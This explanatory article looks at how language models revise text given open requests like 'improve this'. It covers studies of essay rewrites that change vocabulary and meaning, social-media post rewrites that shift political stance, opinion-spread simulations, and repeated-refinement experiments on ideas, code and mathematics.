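# How language models respond when told only to "make it better"

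## What a request to "make it better" leaves open

An open request for improvement, such as "improve this", "make it higher-quality" or "can you polish this up", asks for a better text without saying what would make it better. People send chatbots such requests about emails, essays, job applications and reports. A specific request, such as "make it shorter" or "make it more practical", names the quality to change. A human editor given an open request would have to choose a standard before changing anything, and a chatbot, in effect, has to do the same.

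A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a string of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every token, which averages about three quarters of an English word). It writes by picking a probable word, adding it to the string and repeating the process. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as having two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The model can then continue a complaint email plausibly, but it treats a request to improve the email as more text to continue. Post-training makes the model follow instructions. Developers train it on requests paired with ideal answers, and often also on its own answers, which a second model grades for quality.

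The grading model commonly learns from comparisons in which human raters, or sometimes other models, see two answers to the same request and pick one. The grader learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot's model learns to write answers that the grader scores highly. This process is called preference training, and a model may well get some of its editing habits from it. The target of the training is fairly open. Chatterji and colleagues put "quality" in quotation marks when they describe what a chatbot's training maximises, and add that the metrics for it vary.

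### How often people ask

Editing is among the most common uses of chatbots. For the same study, an automated classifier sorted one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, dated May 2024 to June 2025, into 24 categories. Requests to edit or critique text the user had supplied made up 10.6% of all messages over a year, and more than a third of those classed as "Writing". About two thirds of Writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify existing text, if translations and summaries are included. Writing was more common at work, where it accounted for about 40% of messages in mid-2025.

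Writing's share has dropped since then. OpenAI now publishes a running series based on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined its files and found that Writing made up 34.1% of messages in July 2024 but only 21.4% by September 2026. The series uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 study but samples differently, and their results differ by a couple of points where they overlap (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). If editing still makes up the same share of Writing, which is a guess, about 8% of messages in September 2026 asked for it.

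The daily number of Writing messages roughly quadrupled between June 2024 and June 2025 even though their share shrank, because total traffic grew from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have it produce or edit something. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts, so it probably undercounts business use.

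None of these figures separates open requests from specific ones. The 2025 study's editing category includes both kinds. Sample messages in its classifier prompts include "Rewrite this HR complaint", which is open, and "Rewrite this email to make it more formal", which gives a direction.

### "Better" needs a standard

Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of adjective, and the distinction applies directly to a request to "make it better". "A red book" can be split into two claims, that the thing is a book and that it is red. "A big flea" can't be split this way, because a flea is an animal, so a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he classed "good" as attributive. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car,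 together they know that it is a red car, but they could not find out that it is a good car by combining observations in this way.

So the noun has to supply the standard. The traits that make a knife good are different from those that make a stomach good. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't yet know what "good hygrometer" means, though they know how to find out. Geach compared "good" to "the square of". There is no single number that you can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number still has a definite square. He thought some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", were too empty to supply a standard of goodness without context.

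"Text" is nearly as uninformative as "thing" about what would make something better. "Email" is a bit more informative and "complaint email to a shop" more so, but even that doesn't settle the question, because people complain for different reasons: to get their money back, to get an apology, or to leave a record for a later dispute. Geach held that once we know what an A is, what makes a good A does not depend on people's tastes. That seems right for knives but much less convincing for emails, because two sensible people can want different things from the same email.

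Philosophers have disputed Geach's larger claim that nothing is good without qualification. *Is anything just plain good?* (2015) sets out the two usual objections: that his tests show how people commonly use "good" without showing that an unqualified sense is unintelligible, and that people can talk about goodness as such even if the English word is limited. Even if both objections are correct, they don't help an editor decide which sentences to cut from a complaint, because someone who sends a complaint to a chatbot wants it to be better as a complaint.

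Linguists class "good", like "healthy", as a multidimensional adjective. Whether something is good depends on several qualities together, whereas whether someone is tall depends only on height. An email can be good in some respects, or good except for the last line, but it would be odd to call someone tall in some respects. To call an email good, a speaker has to settle which qualities count, how much each one weighs, and how high the total must be for an email of that kind. To call one email better than another, the speaker doesn't need a minimum total but still has to settle the qualities and their weights.

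Suppose each email has scores for politeness (*p*), force (*f*) and brevity (*b*). If email *x* scores at least as high as email *y* on all three and higher on at least one, then *x* is better however much each quality matters. Correcting a misspelling is usually an improvement of this kind, so open requests still give some guidance. But if *x* is more polite and *y* is more forceful, the ranking depends on the weights in a sum such as *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*f* + *w*₃*b*. A large enough *w*₁ ranks *x* higher, a large enough *w*₂ ranks *y* higher, and "make it better" doesn't specify either weight.

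### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

"Make it better" is slightly vague, but vagueness is not the main problem. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Make it short" is vague because a twenty-word email is short and a nine-hundred-word email is not, but no exact word count marks the boundary.

A sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives the example "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", where either Andrei or the bag has the telescope. Its example of underspecification is "Don't spend too much", which has one meaning but leaves out what the listener should not spend (presumably money, but possibly time). An instruction is underspecified when it leaves undecided something the reader must settle before carrying it out. The paper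 treats ambiguity as a special case of underspecification, since an ambiguous sentence also needs outside information before anyone can act on it.

"Make it better" is underspecified, like "Don't spend too much." If someone writes "I saw the man with the telescope," asking which meaning they intended would resolve the ambiguity. Asking the same about "Make it better" may not help, because the writer may have had nothing more definite in mind.

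People fill such gaps from context. A colleague who gets the complaint knows the shop, the sender's temper and perhaps what happened last time, while a chatbot may have only the email and two or three words of instruction. Wildenburg and colleagues tested how models handle missing information, using 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a fuller version. When asked to interpret an underspecified sentence, the models showed little uncertainty and mostly treated it like the fuller version, as though a default reading had already filled the gap. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all far weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold for today's chatbots.

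### One email, three improvements

Here is a complaint of 41 words, blunt but clear.

> I ordered a desk on 3 March. It arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. I have emailed you twice and nobody has answered. This is pathetic. I want my money back, and I won't be buying from you again.

An editor who took "better" to mean more polite might return this:

> Hello, I'm writing about the desk I ordered on 3 March. It arrived on 2 April with a cracked top, and I haven't yet had a reply to my two emails. I know you may be busy, but I would be grateful if you could arrange a refund. Thank you for your help.

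One who took it to mean more forceful:

> The desk I ordered on 3 March arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. You have ignored two emails about it. Refund the full price within seven days. If you do not, I will dispute the charge with my bank and report you to the consumer authority.

And one who took it to mean shorter:

> The desk I ordered on 3 March arrived with a cracked top. Please refund me.

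Each version is competently edited, and each is best at one thing. The polite version is 53 words long because greetings, thanks and softening phrases take up room, and the softening makes the request easier to put off. The forceful version is 48 words long because it needs a deadline and a consequence, and a threat is hard to make courteous. The brief version is 15 words long because it omits the late delivery and the unanswered emails, the facts that would give a reluctant shop a reason to hurry.

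A compromise is possible:

> The desk I ordered on 3 March arrived with a cracked top. Please refund me by 30 April, or I will dispute the charge with my bank.

At 27 words, this compromise is shorter than the original, more courteous (no "pathetic") and arguably more forceful, since it has a deadline. The original could therefore be improved on all three qualities at once. Choosing between the compromise and the other versions involves trade-offs, because it is less polite than the polite version, less forceful than the forceful one and longer than the brief one. Whether it is better than them again depends on how much weight each quality gets. It also contains a threat that the customer never made, and somebody who only wanted the tone fixed could reasonably object to that.

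### The four undecided matters

An open request, like the one in the email example, leaves whoever carries it out to decide, among other things, whether to improve tone, persuasiveness, length, grammar or level of detail.

Even after an editor chooses which quality to improve, the request leaves open which way to change it. In an email to a shop about a cracked item, an editor who thinks the tone needs work can make it warmer or colder. An editor who thinks the length is wrong can cut text or add an order number and a photograph of the crack, and the shop's returns department might well prefer the longer email.

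"Improve this" also doesn't specify how much of the text an editor may change. Deleting the three words "This is pathetic" makes the email more polite. The polite version above makes it much more polite by replacing almost every sentence, and most of the customer's voice disappears.

Finally, an open request has no set end point. "Fix the spelling" is done when the spelling is right, and "cut it to twenty words" is done at twenty words. But any text can be made "better" again, even one that was just improved, so an editor has to decide at some point that the email is good enough and return it unchanged.

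Specific directions settle only some of these matters. "Make it shorter" specifies the quality to change and the direction, but anything from a light trim to the 15-word version would satisfy it. "Cut it to twenty words" adds a stopping point, but the editor still chooses which facts to cut.

### Measuring a rewrite

To study what models do with this freedom, researchers need to measure how far a rewrite has moved and in which direction. For distance they often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a separate model computes from a text, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The usual way to compare two such lists, **a** and **b**, is the cosine distance:

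*d*(**a**, **b**) = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. For example, the distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so they are very close. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 1 − 0 = 1, the value for lists that point in unrelated directions. A text's drift is its distance from its starting version after one or more revisions.

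Drift measures only how far a revision is from the original. The polite and the forceful email could be equally far from it and have opposite effects on the shop. A small distance doesn't guarantee a similar meaning either, because an embedding can place a sentence close to its negation.

To measure the direction of a change, researchers count things such as words, hedges or exclamation marks, ask human readers, or use a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares texts. Model judges are cheap and can be accurate on narrow questions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, used them to check whether answers met particular requirements and found 95.6% agreement with people on average. That figure doesn't apply when a judge is asked which email is better, because that question is also open and the answer will partly reflect whatever standard the judge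 defaults to. Asking which email is more polite avoids most of this problem.

### Why researchers use open requests as a probe

If someone asks a model for a more polite email and gets one, the instruction explains the politeness, so the result reveals little about the model's own tendencies. A request for only a better email doesn't explain why the result is more polite. In a single case, the original email may simply have been rude. But if a model makes hundreds of different texts more polite, including some that were already courteous, the original texts are no longer a good explanation. A consistent change that the instruction did not name is called a supplied direction. Open requests make these changes easier to see because there is no named quality to mask them. It is harder to determine whether a supplied direction also reveals what the model is aiming at.

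Yang and colleagues indirectly support the method with results from tasks other than editing. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice, describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only half the requirements for the job. Models did 22.6% worse on average on requirements that a prompt left out. Yet in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share of cases was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Models evidently have strong defaults for what a prompt leaves out, and these cover general features of presentation more often than details of the particular case.

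The defaults also vary with the prompt and the model version. Across different prompts, performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. When nobody had asked for skimmable answers, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May 2024 version. An open request therefore shows only how one version of a model responds to one wording, and the next version may not supply the same direction.

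## What models change when told to improve a piece of writing

Different chatbots tend to revise writing in similar ways. When researchers asked models from three companies to revise the same student essays, all three cut pronouns, added adjectives and used more emotional vocabulary. They also replaced far more of the wording than the students did when revising their own essays. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether such rewrites keep the writer's meaning.

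### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The fullest evidence on essays comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It uses ArgRewrite-v2, a public collection of essays in which 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars, as if for a local newspaper's opinion page. The students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each first draft, covering everything from claims and evidence to word choice, and the student then wrote a second draft.

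Abdulhai and colleagues gave the students' first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own second drafts. All three are small, cheap models, and their makers have since released newer ones.

The full general request was "You are given an essay draft. Revise the essay." The researchers ran it once with the expert's comments attached and once without. Only the run without comments is a fully open request, because the comments supply much of the standard for a better essay. The run with comments is the fairer comparison with the students, who had the same advice.

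The researchers measured changes in vocabulary by comparing how often each word appears in the draft and in the revision. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if both texts use the same words equally often and grows as the reviser replaces words, though it isn't the percentage of words replaced. By this measure, the models changed the essays more than the students did. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3, while Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476 after the general request with comments. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays scored above 0.7.

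In the general revisions, pronouns also became 40–60% less frequent, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") 25–50% less frequent, and adjectives 57–90% more frequent. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

When models remove pronouns from an essay, they often remove other signs of the person who wrote it. One student opened by comparing self-driving cars to *Back to the Future* and added that Google was testing them "even as this piece is being written". When asked to expand the essay, Gemini dropped both the film and the aside and wrote instead about the relentless pursuit of technological advancement.

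The models' revisions used more emotional words, both positive and negative. Using a lexicon that links English words to emotions, Abdulhai and colleagues found 37–54% more positive words, 24–38% more negative ones and 17–53% more words associated with trust. (Their introduction describes this as roughly a doubling, which is more than these figures support.) The students' revisions again changed most categories by less than 5%. Some of the rise occurs because cutting words like "I" and "the" increases every other kind of word's share of the text. But pronouns and determiners make up perhaps a fifth of English prose, so losing 40% of them would raise the other shares by less than a tenth. The emotional shifts were larger without the expert's comments.

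The baseline is limited because the students were revising their own work, and authors tend to be attached to their sentences and know what they meant by them. A stranger told to "revise the essay" might also cut the film reference and the first person. The comparison therefore shows that models revise much more heavily than authors do, but not how a model compares with a hired human editor given the same two sentences of instruction.

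### A common direction

The models also changed different essays in similar ways. Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding for each draft and revision, then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly parallel, whichever company had built the model. The models' arrows also ended in a part of the plot that contained no human essays. Among the models, GPT-5 mini had the longest arrows and Claude Haiku the shortest. The pattern appeared with two embedding models, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of either one.

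A two-dimensional plot can make this pattern look tidier than it is. The projection method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions along which the points differ most and discards the rest, so two essays that are close together on the plot may be far apart in a dimension it leaves out. If model rewrites differ from human drafts in some consistent way, the method will also tend to choose that difference as an axis, which makes it prominent. A more direct test would use the full embedding space. It would subtract the draft's embedding from the revision's to get a shift **s**ᵢ for each essay *i*, then average the cosine between pairs of shifts. An average near 1 would mean that the essays move in nearly the same direction, and an average near 0 would mean that their shifts have little direction in common.

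The common direction is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues read it as a change of meaning, towards support for self-driving cars. In one of their examples, a student's opening paragraph set out four objections before siding with the technology. GPT-5 mini kept the verdict and the benefits, but reduced the objections to a clause conceding that the technology is imperfect. This changed the argument, but the case for a general shift in conclusions is based on examples like this one rather than a count of how many of the 86 essays changed sides. Embeddings also respond to style, so rewriting chatty opinion pieces as impersonal reports could move them all in the same direction even if every claim stayed the same.

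All 86 essays are about the same topic, too. Models may be keen on self-driving cars in particular, in which case essays on rent control would drift somewhere else. The losses of pronouns and gains in adjectives seem more likely to carry over, since they have little to do with cars. (Why models from different companies should share a direction at all is a question about how developers train them.)

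### "Minimal" edits and grammar-only edits

The study's most striking claim is that models change meaning even when told to make only minimal edits. The main text describes the prompt as asking for necessary corrections only, but the prompt in the appendix was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model could replace every sentence with one of equal length and still be following that prompt.

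The results look much like those of the general request. Adjectives rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%. With the expert's comments attached, the average vocabulary divergence was between 0.57 and 0.62 for the three models, higher than Claude Haiku's 0.476 after the general request. The word "rewrite" may lead models to change more than "revise" does.

The prompt "Revise this essay for grammar" limited changes much better than the request for "minimal" rewrites. As measured by one embedding model, the "minimal" rewrites by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far from the originals as their grammar edits did.

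The expert's comments also seem to have made the grammar edits look worse. On the other embedding model, grammar edits without comments produced shifts of 0.010 to 0.013. With comments, the shifts for Gemini and GPT-5 mini were about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. A model told to fix the grammar and also given a page of notes about weak evidence has conflicting instructions, which would explain the increase. The smaller shifts are the relevant ones for someone who pastes in an essay and asks for a grammar check, since that request comes without comments.

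Small shifts can still damage an argument. One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument no longer makes sense, yet the embeddings of the two versions would hardly differ.

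### What happened when people wrote with a model

The same team also ran an experiment in which they asked 100 native English speakers living in the United States to each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked, and told the other 45 to write without any model.

The 55 people with access to the model varied widely in how much they used it. The researchers classed 28 as light users, who said that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records supported this, and the other 27 as heavy users. Twelve of the light users refused to use the model for the essay at all.

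A language model then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without a model. If, hypothetically, 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, the heavy users' share would be about 51%. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without a model.

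The 68.9% comes from comparing the 27 heavy users with the 45 people who had no access to the model. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more likely to let a chatbot write the essay. Randomisation protects only the comparison between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. The 68.9% therefore doesn't establish that the model made people neutral, though Abdulhai and colleagues come close to saying so.

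Assume the invented figure of 30% neutral. If the model had no effect on anyone's stance and undecided people simply chose to use it heavily, the access group as a whole would still be 30% neutral. Light users would then have to be unusually opinionated, with only about 10% neutral, to balance the heavy users' 51%. If the model instead caused the whole difference and light users were 30% neutral like everyone else, the access group would be about 40% neutral. With 100 people, the gap between 40% and 30% could easily be luck, so the experiment is too small to settle the matter even with the right comparison.

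I'd-rather-not-say essays are also weaker evidence about revision than about delegation.

Heavy users mostly had the model generate text, and few gave it a finished essay to improve. Some light users asked for advice on a draft and did the rewriting themselves. The light users' essays were among the unassisted ones on the embedding plot.

A third part of the study looked at peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It covered about 9,000 papers, each with one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to a model gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, which is a smaller difference than the full point reported in the abstract. They also mentioned clarity less often and reproducibility more often. These reviews are again examples of models generating text, so they are only indirect evidence about editing.

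Every participant was a native speaker in the United States, so the experiment can't show what happens to other varieties of English. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which found that AI suggestions pull people's writing towards Western styles and flatten cultural detail. That study looked at suggestions made while people write, rather than rewrites of finished text. A model that removes colloquialisms and first-person asides from American students' essays could plausibly also remove features of a dialect.

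### A study that found the meaning intact

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts and scored the results on 57 measures, from word length to persuasiveness. They concluded that the rewrites were shorter, more focused and of higher quality, with the meaning unchanged.

The texts included 402 student essays, a set of very short arguments in English and German, and all three drafts of the same 86 ArgRewrite essays. The models were open and from an older generation. Two were so weak that their output was barely legible, and the most detailed results come from the largest, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The prompt contained the topic, the instruction "Your task is to improve it", and then three demonstrations taken from human revisions.

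Llama shortened the ArgRewrite first drafts by 25% and the third drafts by 37%, but made the very short arguments 40% longer. It mostly merged sentences, about five or six times per first draft, and rarely added or deleted a whole sentence. It used longer words, and a standard reading-ease score dropped by about 40%. Sentiment became slightly more neutral on average, moving from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

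A model judge rated the rewrites higher than the originals for coherence and persuasiveness in nearly every case. Two people also compared originals with rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. Both had helped write the paper, and they agreed on only 65.8% of the texts, which is roughly what chance would produce. If two readers each pick the rewrite 79% of the time but otherwise choose independently, they will agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, of the pairs. So both readers generally preferred the rewrites, but there is no sign that they agreed on which texts the model had improved.

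The claim that meaning survived is weaker. Huber and Niklaus rested it on the stable sentiment, on an automatic analysis of how sentences relate to one another, and on their own reading of ten texts per collection. They did not measure how far each rewrite had moved from its original in meaning. Some of their other results sit awkwardly with the claim:

- Turning a first draft into Llama's version took about 2,050 single-character edits on average, for drafts of about 3,130 characters.
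- Conditional links between statements ("if this, then that") fell by 87% in the first drafts, although the software that detects such links makes a lot of mistakes.
- Where an essay cited references, Llama sometimes invented more of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used the ArgRewrite first drafts, so the choice of essays can't fully explain their different conclusions, although Huber and Niklaus also used other collections. The two studies agree more on style than their conclusions suggest, since both describe heavy rewriting into longer, more formal words.

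The findings on tone seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words, while sentiment scores measure the balance between positive and negative language. For example, if a rewrite raises an essay's positive words from six to nine per hundred and its negative words from four to six, the essay has 50% more emotional words, but the balance is still three to two.

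The models and prompts differed too. Llama was given examples of human revision, which may have led it to work from the existing sentences. GPT-5 mini and the others were given none, and in many runs they had an expert's comments asking for changes to the content. Newer models may also tend to make larger changes.

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably what they measured. Huber and Niklaus asked whether the new text was better than the old one, and Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it resembled what the author would have written. A rewrite can be better than the original and still be unlike anything the author would have written. For example, the students, who had an expert's advice, made their essays about 11% longer between the first and second drafts, whereas Llama, with no advice, made the first drafts 25% shorter. A reader might well prefer Llama's shorter essays.

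### Posts that change sides

A rewrite can easily shift an essay's emphasis without changing its conclusion. A social media post leaves much less room for this, so it is easier to check whether a rewrite still takes the same side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) checked this with nine models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* and found that the side often changed.

The team, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, took people's Twitter posts about six subjects: abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They used two open requests ("Improve the following post" and a request for a more polished version) and one that named a quality, asking for a more engaging post. A system prompt told the model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The essay studies did not explicitly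 ask models to preserve the writer's meaning.

Five classifiers, each using a different embedding model, then scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The table gives the percentage of rewrites that were classified as taking the opposite position from the original.

| Model | Feminism: against to for | Feminism: for to against | Abortion: against to for | Atheism: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
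| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | <1 | 17 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59 | 1 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 | <1 | 18 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The models reversed the stance of posts against feminism far more often than that of posts in favour. Gemma 3 12B reversed 61% of the posts against feminism and fewer than 1% of the posts in favour. Depending on the model, between 15% and 57% of posts denying climate change switched sides. Posts about Trump switched less often, and at similar rates in both directions. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and gpt-oss-20b, generally reversed posts least often, though Luna still reversed nearly one in five of the posts against feminism.

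Some of the flips seem to happen because the model misses sarcasm. One person mocked a United Nations post about cracking ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral took the alarm literally and returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice that ended with a call for climate action. Sarcasm can't explain another case, in which Llama turned a post calling abortion murder into a tribute to strong women with a pro-choice hashtag.

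Tsirtsis and colleagues left rewrites that switched sides out of their main analysis, reasonably, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their views. The remaining rewrites still showed the bias. One post tagged as feminist, a wry remark that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly", scored 0.70. Llama's version described its author as "unapologetically beautiful" and scored 0.97. A user could easily accept that edit without noticing that it removed the joke and expressed a stronger commitment.

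The reliability of these rates depends on the classifiers, which were right on 82% of human-written posts about feminism and 88% of those about abortion. Random errors would not make 61% of posts appear to shift one way and under 1% the other, but a systematic error might. For example, if the human posts against feminism were mostly angry or mocking, the classifiers could have learned to treat a cheerful tone as support, and would then score any polished rewrite as more favourable. The researchers did check that the scores respond to viewpoint. When they gave Gemma a conservative outlook in the system prompt, its bias on abortion weakened and eventually reversed. They also say that human readers should repeat the measurement. Until then, the direction of the shifts seems fairly reliable, and the exact percentages less so.

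The opinions a model states only partly predict how it will edit someone else's post. When the researchers asked each model for a statement on each subject, the opinions it expressed correlated moderately with the direction of its edits (*r* = 0.41). The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked directly, for example, but tended to make atheist posts more religious.

### How small shifts add up across users

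A shift of a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1 hardly matters in one post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask what happens if many people on a network have their posts rewritten by the same system. (This is repetition across people, not repeated revision of one text.) Each person starts with an opinion *x*ᵢ(0) and updates it at every step:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ* *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ(*t*)

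Here *λ* is stubbornness, the weight people keep on their original view. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* listens to person *j*, and *y*ⱼ is the opinion in *j*'s post after the language model has rewritten it. In the simplest version, rewriting moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point *ν*, so that *y* = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *ν*, where *m* is between 0 and 1 and a higher *m* means a lighter edit.

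Suppose that the average opinion is 0.4, that *ν* is 0.8 and that *m* is 0.9. A single round of rewriting moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. But readers respond to the rewritten posts, their own next posts start from slightly shifted opinions, and the model shifts those again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually moves by the one-off shift multiplied by

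(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *λ* = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9 and the average ends up near 0.48. With *λ* = 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the average passes 0.58. If people had almost no attachment to their original views, the multiplier would approach 10 and everyone would drift to 0.8. If people are very stubborn, the multiplier can fall below 1.

The researchers then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the shifts they had measured in Gemma's rewrites. When 60% of users had their posts on abortion rewritten, the long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*, gives a maximum of 9.2, describes only four models, and calls one of them, Qwen3 8B, largely neutral. Those figures presumably come from an earlier version of the paper. In the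 revised version, Qwen3 8B flips 30% of posts against feminism.

The 8.9 is the top of a range, and it depends on the simulation's assumptions that users who adopt the tool accept every rewrite and that readers take each post at face value. Nobody has measured whether real readers' opinions move this way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a live platform to find out. LinkedIn's button for improving posts would have been an obvious place to run it, but LinkedIn withdrew the button in 2026, after more than two years of use.

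## How vague requests compare with specific ones

Someone who dislikes what a model does with "make it better" can instead name the quality they want improved. With the student essays, asking only for grammar corrections led to much smaller changes than asking for a rewrite. In experiments that compare open and specific requests, the specific ones mostly do better. But the advantage depends on naming the right quality, and a prompt that lists too many requirements can do worse than a shorter one.

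### Twelve turns on ideas, code and mathematics

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran the most direct comparison. They took 50 tasks from each of three public collections. In the idea tasks, the model received a keyword, such as "ocean currents", and had to propose a scientific idea in 100 to 200 words. The coding tasks were Python data-analysis problems, with tests to check the programs. The mathematics problems were olympiad-level, rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than two years old.

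The model answered the task in the first turn. In each of the next eleven turns it received its previous answer and a short instruction, which stayed the same throughout the run. Three instructions were open: "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The others gave a specific direction:

- For ideas, "more novel and surprising" or "more practical and feasible".
- For code, refactoring (rewriting a program without changing what it does) for speed or for readability.
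- For mathematics, elaborating on each step or trying an alternative method.

The researchers computed an embedding *V*(*t*) for the answer at each turn *t*. An answer's drift was its cosine distance from the first answer, *d*(*V*(1), *V*(*t*)), and its volatility was its distance from the previous one, *d*(*V*(*t* − 1), *V*(*t*)). They also measured lexical novelty, the share of two- and three-word phrases in an answer that had not appeared in any earlier turn. They checked the code with tests, and used a Gemini model to grade the mathematics and score qualities such as originality and readability.

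For ideas, specific instructions changed the qualities they named. When asked for practicality, Claude produced ideas with near-perfect feasibility scores by the eighth turn. When the models were asked for novelty, originality scores rose in the early turns, and three of the models ended far from where they had started, with drift of 0.73 for Claude, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for gpt-oss-20b. Llama's drift was only 0.38. Its last answers were more than sixteen times as long as its first, but less than a tenth of their phrases were new.

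Claude's first idea about ocean currents was a swarm of small sensors that would follow and map them, and it scored 6 out of 10 for originality. By the third turn, the idea involved quantum-entangled organisms and scored 9, but its feasibility score had dropped to 1. By the twelfth turn, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Claude was repeatedly asked to make the idea "more novel", which specified the quality to increase but set no end point.

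### Elaboration and the mathematics results

The gap between instructions was largest in mathematics. Llama solved 6.9% of the problems on its first attempt. After eleven requests to elaborate, it solved about 82%, compared with about 34% after "improve it" and 44% after "make it better". With 50 problems, that is roughly 41, 17 and 22 correct answers. Chance could easily produce the gap between the two vague requests, but the result for elaboration is well above both.

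Open requests helped Llama here, but much less than elaboration did. They may have helped Claude very little. Claude's accuracy, averaged over all five instructions, rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, but elaboration alone reached 76%. If each instruction counts equally in that average, the other four averaged about (5 × 45.2 − 76) / 4 = 37.5%, only about five points above the starting accuracy.

In one run with "improve it", Claude worked on a problem about a graph that joins two numbers when their sum is a perfect square. It found the right threshold, 14, on the third turn and kept it until the seventh, when it switched to 15 and never went back. The instruction didn't indicate whether the answer was right, so a correct solution was as open to revision as a wrong one.

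Specific requests didn't always work better than vague ones. When Llama was asked for an alternative method, its accuracy ended at 0.22 or lower, below the results for both "improve it" and "make it better". Asking it to elaborate was equally specific and did help, presumably because writing out each step gave the model more chances to find a mistake, even though the request was for detail rather than correctness. A user would have to know this in advance to choose elaboration over an alternative method.

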